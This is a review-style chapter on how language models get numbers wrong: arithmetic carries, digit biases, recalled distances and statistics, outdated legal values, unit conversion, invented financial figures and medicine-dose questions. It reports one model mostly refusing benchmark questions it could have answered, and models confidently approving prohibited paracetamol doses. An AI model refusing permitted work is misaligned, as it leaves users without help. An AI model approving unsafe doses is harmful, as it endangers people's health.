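The same carry errors occur in much larger models. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked models to add two numbers of equal length, with 100 sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits. They counted two kinds of error. In a *close carry* error, the model carries from a column that adds up to 9 or fails to carry from one that adds up to 10. In a *misalignment* error, it shifts one of the numbers sideways before adding.

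Together, these accounted for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Most of Claude's errors were close carries, while misalignment was more common in the other two models.

The two kinds of error differ greatly in how far they put the answer off. The sum of 555,555 and 123,456 is 679,011. Shifting the first number by one place gives 5,679,006, more than eight times the correct sum. Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly shifted numbers by one place, while Claude Opus 4.1 mostly shifted them by three, which makes one of the numbers a thousand times too large. Bie and colleagues link this to tokens that hold up to three digits. GPT-5, which has such tokens, was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three.

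Close carry errors seemed to occur largely independently of one another. If a model gets each close carry wrong with probability *p*, it gets a sum with *n* of them right with probability

$$(1-p)^n$$

A sum of about 75 digits typically contains 15 close carries. If a model has a 1% chance of getting each one wrong, it gets the whole sum right 86% of the time. A well-calibrated model should therefore assign lower confidence to a sum with many close carries than to an equally long sum with few.

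Models from 2026 still make more errors on longer numbers. Ni tested three model families on basic number tasks, including arithmetic, comparison and conversion between formats. GPT-5.4 answered exactly right 76.6% of the time on numbers of ordinary length and 40.2% on longer ones. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 82.2% to 50.0%. On the longer numbers, 65.2% of GPT-5.4's digits and 62.0% of Claude's were correct, so many of the wrong answers were partly right.

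Reasoning before answering reduced the loss of accuracy on longer numbers. With minimal reasoning, Gemini 3's accuracy fell from 92.5% on numbers of ordinary length to 63.4% on longer ones. With high reasoning, which used 21 times as many tokens, it fell only from 86.4% to 85.0%, but it was less accurate on numbers of ordinary length than with minimal reasoning. None of these tests includes a model from the second half of 2026.

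### Multiplication

Long multiplication is a series of additions, so models might make the same kinds of errors in both. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, tested this on five small models with 16,991 problems, from one digit times one digit up to three digits times four digits. Each prompt contained only the problem and an equals sign, so the models had to write the answer without any working.

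The addition pattern did not hold for Qwen3.5-2B's answers on two-digit problems. When Bolton and colleagues fitted the noise formula to those answers, it predicted the errors worse than a flat line would. The errors were spread over all potentials instead of clustering near whole numbers.

One likely reason is that carries are much larger in multiplication. When a model adds three numbers, the potential stays below 3. In 99 × 99, the tens column adds up to 162, and the potential for the hundreds is about 17. If the noise grows with the size of the potential, a 3% error would shift the estimate by half a unit, which is enough to blur the pattern. The study didn't test this.

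Qwen3.5-2B made a different kind of error, usually replacing an odd tens digit with another odd digit or an even one with another even digit. For example, it might write 2,746 for 47 × 58 instead of 2,726. Of its 3,542 wrong tens digits, 92.7% had the same parity as the correct digit. Choosing wrong digits at random would give 44.4%, because four of the nine possible wrong digits share the correct digit's parity.

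| Model, most accurate first | Wrong tens digits with the right parity | Problems right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 69.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 92.7% | 56.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 67.9% | 50.4% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 44.0% | 28.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.2% | 25.0% |

Bolton and colleagues suggest that Qwen models track a digit's parity (odd or even) more reliably than its exact value. The Llama and Gemma models showed no such effect, but they also got far more problems wrong, so near-random guessing could have hidden one. Accuracy alone can't explain the differences between models, though, because Qwen3.5-0.8B was more accurate than Qwen3.5-2B but showed a much weaker effect.

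In the ten-thousands and hundred-thousands columns, Qwen3.5-2B's errors looked more like those in addition, with 64% and 85% of them off by one.

### What a small average can hide

The mean relative error of Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers was only 1.1%, so most of them must have been close. But a mean this low leaves room for a few very large errors. If 99% of the wrong answers were off by 0.2% and the other 1% were ten times too small, the mean would also be 1.1%:

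$$0.99 \times 0.2\% + 0.01 \times 90\% \approx 1.1\%$$

The mean error limits how many of Qwen3.5-2B's roughly 7,400 wrong answers could be far off. Even if every other error were negligible, at most about 90 answers could be ten times too small, or about 9 ten times too large. The mean doesn't show whether any errors that large occurred. They may be acceptable when estimating a crowd, but when calculating doses, those 9 answers could matter more than all the others.

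The size of an error depends mainly on which column is wrong. If a digit *k* places to the left of the ones column is off by *d*, the number changes by *d* × 10^*k*. For the ones digit itself *k* is 0, and for digits after the decimal point it is negative. The syrup dose of 11.25 mL shows what an error of a single unit does in each column:

| Wrong column | Answer | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
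| Tens | 21.25 mL | 89% |
| Ones | 12.25 mL | 8.9% |
| Tenths | 11.35 mL | 0.9% |
| Hundredths | 11.26 mL | 0.09% |

An off-by-one error in the third or any later digit changes a number by at most 1%, so a check with a 5% tolerance would never detect it. This applies to most digits of a ten-digit sum, but a dose usually has only two or three digits, so it applies to at most one of them.

Errors in later digits can also partly cancel an earlier one. In the trillion-sized sum above, the wrong millions digit alone would have made the answer a million too high. But the model then wrote 000 instead of 899 in the next three places, so its answer was only 101,000 too high, less than one part in ten million.

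Small models can be accurate overall and still make errors in the digits that matter most. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) tested Gemma 2 2B on 319,972 additions with results below 1,000. The model got only 1.04% of them wrong, but the hundreds digit was wrong in 3,328 of those 3,329 answers. The ones digit was wrong in only 16% of them, so a user who checked just the last digit, as people often do with sums, would have missed most of the errors.

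### A preference for small digits

Some errors may come from the digits that models see most often in training. In many collections of real figures, such as populations and prices, small first digits are more common than large ones. *Benford's law* gives the share of numbers that begin with the digit *d*:

$$P(d) = \log_{10}\left(1 + \frac{1}{d}\right)$$

Under Benford's law, about 30% of the numbers in many real-world datasets begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9. *Benford's Curse* reports that the digits in Olmo-mix-1124, a large public collection of training text, follow this law closely. The paper examines whether models learn this imbalance and then write too many small digits even in calculations.

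Researchers built a test of seven kinds of problem, such as division, linear equations and number sequences, in which all ten digits appear equally often in the correct answers. They gave it to six open models. In Mistral-7B's answers, the digit 1 often made up more than 12% of the digits instead of 10%, and 8 and 9 appeared too rarely. The imbalance was stronger in its mistakes. The first digit that differed from the correct answer had a distribution close to Benford's law.

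They traced the preference to neurons in the models' last layers that raise the probability of particular digits. The neurons' preference for each digit correlated strongly (0.949) with how common that digit is in the training text. However, this correlation is based on only ten digits, and it can't show that the training text caused the preference.

The researchers then tested whether the preference causes errors. They switched off the 0.01% of neurons that most favoured the digit 1, but only while the model was writing digits. This made the digit rarer and corrected some wrong answers. In one set of problems, the share of 1s among Llama2-7B's digits fell from 16.3% to 11.2%. One model had solved an equation correctly up to 5,856 ÷ 366 but then written 161, about ten times the correct answer. With the neurons off, it wrote 16.

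Switching off the neurons raised accuracy by an average of only about 0.2 percentage points across four models and four kinds of problem. Accuracy rose in 11 of the 16 comparisons, fell in four and stayed the same in one. For Qwen2.5-7B on linear equations, switching them off corrected 5.05% of the answers, but accuracy rose by only 0.68 points, so about 4.4% of the answers must have gone from right to wrong. Almost any disturbance would correct some answers and spoil others, so a stronger test would compare these neurons with an equal number chosen at random.

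The researchers call the result causal evidence that digit preferences lead to errors. They don't claim causal evidence that the training text produces those preferences, since that would require training models on text with different digit frequencies. The models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether larger ones have the same preference. The evidence supports a real but small effect, which matters most when a model is already unsure of a digit.

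### Everyday calculations

*The ORCA Benchmark* (Herambourg, Siuda et al., 2025) tested models on more realistic tasks than long sums without any working. Its 500 practical problems cover topics such as savings, body mass index and electrical circuits. Omni Calculator, a company that runs a website of calculators, built the test and took the correct answers from its own calculators. The paper recommends that models leave arithmetic to dedicated calculators, a conclusion that suits the company's business but may still be right.

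In October 2025, the researchers asked five models the questions through the developers' own chat interfaces. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 63.0% right, Grok 4 62.8%, DeepSeek V3.2 52.0%, ChatGPT-5 49.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 45.2%. Of the errors, 34.7% were rounding or precision errors, 33.4% were calculation errors, 13.4% were wrong formulas, 11.8% were wrong assumptions and 0.0% were unit errors.

The marking was very strict, because an answer had to match every digit that Omni's calculator displayed. The labels also describe the cause of an error and reveal little about its size, as some of the paper's examples show:

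| Problem | Correct answer | Model's answer | Relative error | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings after 18 months | $53,892.27 | $53,890.45 | 0.003% | rounding |
| Body mass index | 31.9 | 31.8 | 0.3% | rounding |
| Savings after 18 months | $53,892.27 | $53,908.65 | 0.03% | calculation |
| Lottery odds, 1 in … | 520,521 | 401,397 | 23% | calculation |
| Area of a six-pointed star | 129.9 cm² | 21.65 cm² | 83% | formula |
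| Power lost in a resistor | 42 mW | 294 mW | 600% | wrong parameter |

With a 5% tolerance, the first three answers would count as correct. If the tolerance covered every rounding error, the models' average accuracy would rise from 54% to about 70%. Much of the apparent unreliability therefore comes from differences few users would notice.

The absence of unit errors is uncertain evidence because the count depends on how the graders distinguished unit errors from rounding errors. The paper's list of categories combines the two, while its results separate them. The finding also conflicts with *WirelessBench*, where unit mix-ups and order-of-magnitude mistakes made up 23% of errors. Engineering problems that combine several units give a model more chances to confuse them.

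Answers without unit errors can still be far off. The resistor answer, for example, was seven times too high for another reason. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, *Enhancing Numerical Prediction in LLMs via Smooth MMD Alignment* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, was off by a power of ten in only 16 of 1,319 answers after ordinary fine-tuning, but by at least 50% in another 331. Together, these made up more than half of its wrong answers. ORCA's breakdown doesn't sort errors by size, so it can't show whether the same is true of larger models.

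## Errors in distances, statistics and other recalled numbers

A model can get a number wrong without making an arithmetic error, because it recalls the wrong value, estimates one it never learned or mixes up the unit. Distances are a useful first case because a model can either recall a published figure or recall where both places are and calculate the distance between them.

### Recalling a distance or working it out

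Recall alone can cover only a small share of journeys. Truong, Lau and Qi (2026), in *GPSBench*, tested how models handle coordinates, using 18,196 places around the world. Those places form about 166 million pairs, and few web pages can state the distance between two small towns on different continents. A model that had learned the coordinates could calculate any of these distances with the haversine formula:

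$$d = 2R\arcsin\sqrt{\sin^2\frac{\Delta\phi}{2} + \cos\phi_1\cos\phi_2\sin^2\frac{\Delta\lambda}{2}}$$

Here $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ are the two latitudes, $\Delta\phi$ and $\Delta\lambda$ are the differences in latitude and longitude, and *R* is the Earth's radius, 6,371 km. The formula gives a distance of 8,610.5 km from Djenné in Mali to Parbhani in India.

Without tools, the 14 models were fairly good at this calculation when the prompt supplied both sets of coordinates. Each model's score was 100% minus its average percentage error. GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 99.9%, the average score was 90.6%, and Qwen3-8B came last with 68.2%.

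The models were much worse at recalling coordinates. Given a town's name and either its latitude or its longitude, they gave the other to within 0.1° only 8.3% of the time on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, at 12.4%. A tenth of a degree of latitude is about 11 km, so the margin was not especially tight. But some of the places were obscure, such as a San Diego at 10.3° north that is not the one in California.

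An error in a town's location matters most when the distance being calculated is short. If a model puts each of two towns 11 km from its true position, the distance between them can be off by at most 22 km, which is 22% of a 100 km distance but only 0.2% of a 10,000 km one. Errors in the calculation itself have no such limit. When Truong and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 for the area enclosed by four places in Australia, it named the right formula but skipped most of the working and answered 2,200,000 km², about six times the true area of 371,518 km².

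### Distances between cities

The most detailed results for distances given without coordinates come from *GPT4GEO* (Roberts, Das and colleagues, 2023), which asked GPT-4 for the straight-line distances between 40 pairs of cities in each of 24 groups, sorted by continent and population. The table shows the average relative error.

| Continent | Under 20,000 people | Under 100,000 | Under 500,000 | Over 500,000 |
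|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 17.2% | 19.3% | 12.4% | 14.2% |
| North America | 51.0% | 51.7% | 11.1% | 12.6% |
| South America | 32.0% | 44.5% | 28.6% | 20.4% |
| Asia | 33.7% | 27.3% | 24.8% | 18.3% |
| Africa | 33.4% | 25.9% | 23.5% | 18.3% |
| Oceania | 21.1% | 25.7% | 12.4% | 0.6% |

On every continent, the error was smaller for the largest cities than for the smallest towns. Differences between continents are harder to interpret because the choice of cities strongly affects the result. In another sample of European cities with more than 100,000 people, the average error was 22.8%. Even that is far better than chance, since shuffling the true distances among the pairs gave an error of 152%.

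The 51% figure for small North American towns may be partly due to ambiguity in the prompt, which gave only each town's name and country. The database used in both studies lists 34 places called Springfield, so GPT-4 may often have given a reasonable distance to the wrong town.

Roberts and colleagues report only the size of the errors, so it isn't clear whether GPT-4 tended to overstate or understate distances. *Are Large Language Models Geospatially Knowledgeable?* (2023) reports a correlation of 0.92 between predicted and true distances, but this doesn't show the direction of the errors either, because a model that doubled every distance would still have a correlation of 1.

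No one appears to have repeated the city-pair test on current models, but there is some newer evidence on qualitative judgements of distance. *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' handling of "close" and "far" gets worse at the scale of a continent. The boundary between the two also shifts when a question lists candidate places, so a good score on multiple-choice questions may partly depend on the options listed.

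### The pull of well-known places

When models get a location wrong, they tend to choose a larger or more famous place. When Truong and colleagues gave coordinates and asked for the city, the models named the right country 59% to 97% of the time but the right city only 1% to 23% of the time. A common mistake was to name a bigger town nearby. GPT-4.1, for instance, placed a point in Emure-Ekiti, Nigeria, in the state capital Akure. Accuracy varied by region, from 14.7% in North America to 2.6% in South Asia. Roberts and colleagues instead asked GPT-4 for the coordinates of named settlements and found larger errors for smaller settlements. The largest error was 4,000 km.

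Street-level questions are still very hard for the newest models. In *LimoBench*, Choudhary, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked models 70 questions about West Lafayette, a small city in Indiana, three times each. Without tools, Claude Opus 5.5 had the best overall score, 12.0%, and GPT-6 Sol scored 11.5%. No model got more than 13.3% of the coordinates or route lengths right (four of 30 attempts). Raising GPT-6 Luna's reasoning effort from low to high improved its overall score only from 3.1% to 4.3%, presumably because reasoning can't supply a street plan that the model never learned. The haversine formula is of little use for route lengths because it ignores bends in the road.

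The marking was strict, requiring coordinates to be within 50 m and route lengths within 1%, or 30 m for a 3 km bicycle ride. But many errors were much larger than these limits. In a smaller trial with GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, average location errors ranged from hundreds of metres to several kilometres. They were generally larger in West Lafayette and Indianapolis than in Chicago and New York, although each average covers only ten questions.

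None of these studies asked the models how sure they were, so it is unknown whether their stated confidence in a distance falls as the error grows. GPT-4o's confidence barely changes on other kinds of facts, which gives little reason to expect it to here. The closest evidence comes from repeated answers to the same question. In *The World As Large Language Models See It*, Abbasi, Weinberger and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash 100 times each for the coordinates of St. Anne's Column, a monument in Innsbruck.

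| | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer, distance north of the column | 214 m | 316 m |
| North–south standard deviation of the answers | 153 m | 18.5 m |
| Root-mean-square error of the answers | 268 m | 317 m |

Gemini's answers were less spread out than GPT-4o's but further off on average, so an evaluator who judged uncertainty by spread would have trusted Gemini more. The column lies inside the region that should hold 95% of GPT-4o's answers, but about 17 standard deviations from the centre of Gemini's. The number of decimals didn't indicate accuracy either, because the prompt asked for six, which implies a precision of about 11 cm. Abbasi and colleagues suspect that famous buildings to the north, such as the Golden Roof, shifted the answers towards them. That fits the wider pattern, but it is a guess about a single monument.

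### Heights and national statistics

GPT-4's errors on well-documented quantities were often much smaller than its errors on distances. Roberts and colleagues compared its answers with published figures:

| Quantity | Average relative error | Largest errors |
|---|---|---|
| Heights of the 300 tallest mountains | 0.07% | about 4% |
| Life expectancy by country | under 2% | just over 10% |
| Land area by country | about 3% | over 20% for six countries |
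| Population by country | 3.6% | much higher for small countries |
| CO₂ emissions per person by country | over 20% | over 150% for two countries |

Mountain heights hardly change, and many pages repeat the same figure. A country's emissions change from year to year, and estimates may differ between sources, so a model's training data probably contains several values for them.

Abbasi and colleagues asked language models for elevations that no page lists, at 840 points on a grid across Austria. GPT-4o's answers were too low by 114 m on average and Gemini 2.0 Flash's by 44 m, but individual errors were much larger, with standard deviations of 344 m and 394 m. Some of this error comes from the test itself, because the prompt asked about a point but the reference value was the median height of a 10 km square. In the Alps, those can differ by hundreds of metres.

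### Values that were once correct

A model can recall a number accurately from its training data and still be wrong because the number has since changed. In *norregel*, Nicolaysen (2026) built a benchmark from Norwegian statutes, regulations and parliamentary decisions to separate outdated values from other errors. Its main set has 880 questions, each asking for an amount in kroner, a percentage, an age limit or a multiple of the national insurance base on a stated date. The benchmark includes the dated history of every rule. An answer counts as outdated if it matches an earlier value, and as wrong if it matches neither the correct value nor an earlier one.

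Nicolaysen ran the test twice in October 2026. The table gives each model's result from the first run that included it.

| Model | Correct | Outdated | Wrong | No usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46.7% | 6.5% | 46.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.1% | 8.8% | 37.3% | 8.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43.9% | 11.2% | 44.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.2% | 6.5% | 40.9% | 12.4% |
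| Gemma 4 31B | 11.7% | 5.5% | 81.6% | 1.2% |
| NB-Llama 8B | 8.5% | 1.2% | 21.6% | 68.6% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 7.6% | 4.0% | 50.0% | 38.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.5% | 0.1% | 5.5% | 94.0% |

A ninth model, NorMistral 7B, gave almost no usable answers.

Outdated values were a minority of the errors. Claude Opus 5.5 gave 57 outdated values, typically one year old, and 359 values that appear nowhere in the rule's recorded history. Some of those 359 may be real values from before the record starts, so the number of invented values could be lower. The count of outdated answers could also be too low, because in 234 questions the correct value had also applied at some earlier time, and an answer recalled from that time could be counted as correct.

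Claude Opus 5.5 was right on 70.8% of the percentages but only 32.9% of the amounts in kroner. Percentages usually have fewer digits, and many may change less often, but the benchmark doesn't test either explanation.

Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly declined to answer. In a random sample, all 30 of its unusable answers were refusals. It answered 53 questions in the first run and got only 7.5% of them right, so declining often did not make its remaining answers reliable.

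In the second run, the share of outdated answers was 17.8 percentage points higher for rules that changed after a model's training data ends. One would expect such a difference, but Nicolaysen doesn't regard it as robust. Those rules also had a larger number of earlier values, so a random guess was more likely to match one of them. When Nicolaysen counted only the most recent earlier value, the difference shrank to 3.9 points, with a 95% interval from −3.6 to 12.7.

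Repeating a question may not expose an outdated value, since the model may have read that value many times in texts that were correct when written. In the second run, the two Gemma models' answers fell into the same class on all 880 questions in two further rounds. The other models' answers did so on 94% to 100% of a sample of 100. This is weak evidence because the temperature was zero. A proper test would sample at a higher temperature and check whether outdated answers vary less than invented ones.

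### Millions, billions and *yi*

Converting between number systems can make a value wrong by a power of ten even when every digit is right. English has separate words for a thousand, a million and a billion, while Chinese has *wan* (万) for ten thousand and *yi* (亿) for a hundred million. So 1000亿 dollars is 1,000 × 10⁸, or 100 billion, and a translator has to change both the number and the unit.

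In *Investigating Numerical Translation with Large Language Models*, Tang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested how well nine open models translated ten types of number taken from business documents. They counted a translation as correct if the number matched any form on a list of acceptable ones. Accuracy on large units averaged 81.9% from English to Chinese and 78.0% from Chinese to English. Accuracy on plain decimals, which a model only has to copy, was about 99% in both directions.

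The averages combine models with very different accuracy. From Chinese to English, GLM-4-9B-Chat got 98.9% of the large units right and BLOOMZ-7B-MT got 11.1%. Without BLOOMZ, the average would be 86%. Larger models weren't always more accurate. In the same direction, Llama 3.1 70B scored 82.7% and the 8B version scored 87.3%.

One sample sentence, about a company's finances, shows how large the errors can be:

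| Chinese amount | Correct | Model's translation | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000亿 | $100 billion | $10 billion (Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.1 |
| 5000万 | $50 million | $500 million (Llama 3.1 70B) | 10 |
| 三千五百亿 | $350 billion | $3.5 trillion (Llama 3.1 405B) | 10 |
| 134亿 | $13.4 billion | $3.4 billion (Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.25 |

Three of the four are exact tenfold errors, and the last is a dropped digit. Tang and colleagues don't report how common each kind was across the whole set.

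Stating the conversion rule in the prompt helped only a little in most cases. It raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 74.3% to 76.8% into Chinese and from 87.3% to 89.7% into English. In one example, the model turned 1000亿 into a trillion even though the prompt included the rule that 10亿 is a billion. When asked to work step by step, it wrote 100,000,000,000 correctly but then labelled it "1 billion". The test included no commercial language models, and its newest models date from 2024, so current models may do much better.

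### Invented figures in financial summaries

Sometimes there is no correct number to recall or convert, and the model should not give one. Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, studied whether training on financial text makes a model more likely to give one anyway. They trained two versions of Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, an old and small model, one on 1,000 examples of financial writing and the other on 3,500 examples that also included financial questions and calculations. Each version summarised 240 texts, half of which contained no absolute amounts.

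Li and Liu sort inventions by how hard they are to detect:

| Level | Example | How to find it | Original model | Financial writing | Writing, questions and calculations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overt | "USD 1.3 billion" | search for currency signs next to numbers | 5.4% | 82.5% | 90.8% |
| Covert but explicit | "3.3 billion" | extract every quantity and compare it with the source | 3.3% | 34.6% | 45.8% |
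| Covert and implicit | "revenue increased" | interpret the claim and look for support | 17.9% | 3.8% | 13.3% |

(The abstract puts the 90.8% at 98%, but the detailed results support the lower figure.)

The automatic detector wrongly flagged the original model for amounts it had copied correctly from company reports, and for faithful paraphrases such as "remained stable", which account for most of the 17.9%. The texts without absolute amounts give a cleaner comparison because the models had no amounts to copy. On those texts, the overt rate was 0.8% for the original model, 96.7% after training on financial writing and 90.0% after the broader training.

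Many of the invented figures recurred across summaries. "USD 3.3 billion" appeared in 37% of the first trained model's summaries, and "USD 1011 million" in half of the second's, whatever the source text was about. *CartoMapQA* (2025), a test of map reading, reports a similar pattern. Qwen-VL 2.5 72B often gave the same few route lengths regardless of the map.

A version trained only on calculations got 32% of 50 financial problems right to within 1%, compared with none for the original model. But adding calculations and questions to the financial writing made overt inventions more common instead of restoring the model's restraint. The larger number of training examples can't explain this, because 3,500 examples of financial writing alone led to a rate of 64.6%, although that model's output was repetitive, which gave it fewer chances to invent things. The result may depend on the training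 examples, which were largely synthetic, and Li and Liu tested only one base model.

### Telling the errors apart

The logarithmic error, which is ±1 when a number is off by a factor of ten, separates these mistakes fairly well. The second row assumes a rate that rises by 4% a year.

| Kind of error | Example | Log error |
|---|---|---|
| Near miss | distance between large European cities, 14% off | about ±0.06 |
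| Outdated value | last year's rate given for this year | −0.02 |
| Wrong unit | 1000亿 dollars translated as $10 billion | −1 |
| Plausible invention | a cash flow that the source never mentions | undefined |

A smaller error can do more harm than a larger one. A 5% tolerance would accept last year's rate, which misstates the law, and reject a distance that is good enough for planning a trip. A tenfold error is the easiest to spot if the reader has any sense of the right size, for example from another amount in the same report. An invented cash flow has no true value in the source to compare it with and may be plausible for a company of that size, so the reader has to check the source to find that the number isn't there.

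## Medicine doses

Questions about doses combine almost every kind of number covered so far. To judge whether an adult can take another tablet of paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States), a model has to recall the limits for that product, read the earlier doses in the question and add them up. For a child, it also has to calculate the dose from body weight and convert milligrams into millilitres, as in the syrup example. If the question leaves out something that could change the answer, the model should point that out instead of guessing.

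Product strength is easy to overlook. *Promoting Appropriate Use of Drugs in Children* (2012) warns that paracetamol drops may contain five times as much of the drug per millilitre as syrup, so a parent who measures the syrup volume from a bottle of drops could give five times the dose. Dose limits also differ between adult tablets. The table lists the rules that Kousar, Han and colleagues (2026) took from US labels in *Can I Take Another Dose?* These rules are not dosing advice.

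| Product | Single dose | Interval | 24-hour limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tylenol Regular Strength (325 mg paracetamol) | 650 mg | 4–6 hours | 3,250 mg |
| Tylenol Extra Strength (500 mg paracetamol) | 1,000 mg | 6 hours | 3,000 mg |
| Advil (200 mg ibuprofen) | 200 mg, or 400 mg if 200 mg doesn't work | 4–6 hours | 1,200 mg |

Someone who takes 1,000 mg of Extra Strength every six hours follows the rules for single dose and interval but takes 4,000 mg in a day, 1,000 mg over the daily limit. The stronger tablets have the lower daily limit, so a model may apply the wrong one if the user hasn't said which product they have.

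### How often people get doses wrong

Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Global Prevalence and Associated Factors of Medication Errors in Hospitalized Pediatric Patients*, combined 61 studies of children in hospital and found errors in 28% of prescriptions and 32% of the times staff gave a medicine. Those figures cover every kind of medication error. In *Clinical Factors Associated With Patterns of Medication Errors Among Pediatric Hospitalized Patients* (2026), a study of hospitals in Northwest Ethiopia, wrong doses were the most common error, accounting for 77 of 254.

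Tenfold errors are rarer. *Tenfold medication errors* (Doherty and Donnell, 2012) found 252 of them among 6,643 medication incident reports from one children's hospital over five years, or 3.8%. Of those 252 reports, 22 described harm to a patient. Common causes included miscalculated doses, misplaced decimal points and confusion over zeros. Staff filed the reports voluntarily, so the true number of errors was probably higher.

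Errors at home more often involve timing and repetition. The *2013 Annual Report of the American Association of Poison Control Centers* records 289,699 medication mistakes reported to US poison centres that year. In 28.2% of them, someone accidentally took or gave a medicine twice, and in 10.3% the doses were too close together. Confused units accounted for 3.6%, but more than half of those cases involved children aged five or under.

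### DoseBench

Kousar and colleagues built DoseBench to test whether models can make the decisions that people face at home. It contains 230 questions about adult doses of paracetamol and ibuprofen: 145 from Reddit, 77 adapted from public medical datasets and 8 that the researchers wrote. Two annotators independently marked each question "yes" if the label rules permit the dose, "no" if they prohibit it, and "ambiguous" if the answer depends on missing information or clinical judgement. They agreed on 222 of the 230. The final set has 74 "yes", 114 "no" and 42 "ambiguous" questions.

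Eight models each answered every question five times at a temperature of 0.7. Each response had to include a short explanation, one of the three decisions and a confidence score from 1 to 10. Kousar and colleagues took the most common of the five decisions as the model's final answer and counted ties as wrong. The *false approval rate* is the share of the 114 prohibited doses that a model approved.

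| Model | Correct | False approval rate | Ambiguous questions recognised | Agreement across five runs | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.0% | 28.9% | 33.3% | 82.9% | 0.313 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 53.0% | 14.0% | 57.1% | 86.0% | 0.237 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 57.8% | 24.6% | 16.7% | 90.6% | 0.292 |
| Mistral-7B | 44.8% | 60.5% | 7.1% | 85.1% | 0.405 |
| Llama-3-8B | 49.6% | 36.0% | 19.0% | 80.5% | 0.325 |
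| GPT-4o-mini | 54.3% | 48.2% | 9.5% | 92.6% | 0.332 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 62.2% | 22.8% | 69.0% | 87.4% | 0.234 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 54.8% | 14.9% | 78.6% | 93.6% | 0.346 |

These are poor results. A program that always answered "no" would get 49.6% right, the same as Llama-3-8B and more than Mistral-7B, and would never approve a prohibited dose. Accuracy is also a poor measure of danger. Qwen2.5-14B and GPT-4o-mini were about equally accurate, but GPT-4o-mini approved more than three times as many prohibited doses.

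A model can have a low false approval rate and still fail to recognise many prohibited doses. GPT-5.6-terra approved 17 of the 114 prohibited doses and rejected 55. On the other 42, it answered "ambiguous" or had no majority answer. For someone about to take too much, an "ambiguous" answer is safer than approval, but it isn't an instruction to stop.

Part of the low accuracy may come from a mismatch between the prompt and the marking. The prompt told models to answer "ambiguous" when a decision would require unsupported assumptions, but the annotators assumed a healthy adult unless the question indicated otherwise. A model that answered "ambiguous" because it didn't know the condition of the user's liver would be following the prompt but would still be marked wrong. This could help explain why GPT-5.6-terra approved only 38 of the 74 permitted doses, but it doesn't explain the false approvals.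 The published results don't show how often models lost marks this way.

Five of the eight models are open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters from older generations, and GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024. Only GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.6-terra are from 2026, and Kousar and colleagues ran both with reasoning effort set to "none". In Ni's tests, reasoning made Gemini 3 much more reliable on long numbers, so it might also help with questions about several doses spread over a day. No published study seems to have tested current flagship models on these questions with reasoning turned on.

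### How a double dose passed

A Reddit user asked whether it was safe to take 2,000 mg of paracetamol at once, twice a day. GPT-4o-mini approved this with a confidence of 9 out of 10. Its explanation was that the usual maximum is 4,000 mg a day, which two doses of 2,000 mg do not exceed. Its only caveat was that people with liver problems or other conditions should consult a professional.

| Check | Proposed | Limit | Result |
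|---|---|---|---|
| Daily total, general maximum | 4,000 mg | 4,000 mg | just within the limit |
| Daily total, Extra Strength label | 4,000 mg | 3,000 mg | too much |
| Single dose | 2,000 mg | 1,000 mg | twice the limit |
| Interval | not stated | 6 hours | can't be checked |

The model did the arithmetic correctly and recalled the right general daily maximum, but it stopped after the first check and missed the single-dose limit. It could recall that limit, because when another user asked about taking 1,500 mg at once, it rejected the dose because a single dose is typically 1,000 mg. Its confidence in that correct answer was also 9 out of 10.

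The word "daily" or a total in the question may lead a model to use the daily limit, but two examples can't establish that. A test of recalled facts would miss this error, because GPT-4o-mini would presumably give either limit correctly if asked for it on its own.

### Confidence and repetition as warnings

The models' stated confidence was a poor indicator of errors like this one. GPT-5.6-terra's confidence averaged 92% when it was right and 86% when it was wrong. Qwen2.5-14B had the largest difference, 79% against 66%, and Llama-3-8B the smallest, 82% against 81%. The expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.234 to 0.405, so even the best-calibrated model's confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 23 percentage points.

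For the five open models, Kousar and colleagues also measured the probability of the token for the chosen decision. The ECE of this probability ranged from 0.331 to 0.450 and was higher than the ECE of stated confidence for every model. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the models made these decisions in response to a separate prompt that didn't ask for an explanation first.

Asking again didn't help much either. GPT-5.6-terra was the most consistent model, with 93.6% of its answers matching its most common answer to the same question, but only 126 of its 230 final answers (54.8%) were right. For the average to be that high, all five answers must have been the same on at least 156 questions. The model must therefore have given the same wrong answer all five times on at least 30 questions, where asking again would have made a user more confident in a mistake.

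Models look much better calibrated on medical exams. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, gave six models 2,000 multiple-choice questions from MedMCQA, a dataset drawn from Indian medical entrance exams. After each answer, the model rated its certainty from 0 to 100. The ECE ranged from 0.06 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.127 for GPT-4o, and GPT-5's was 0.063.

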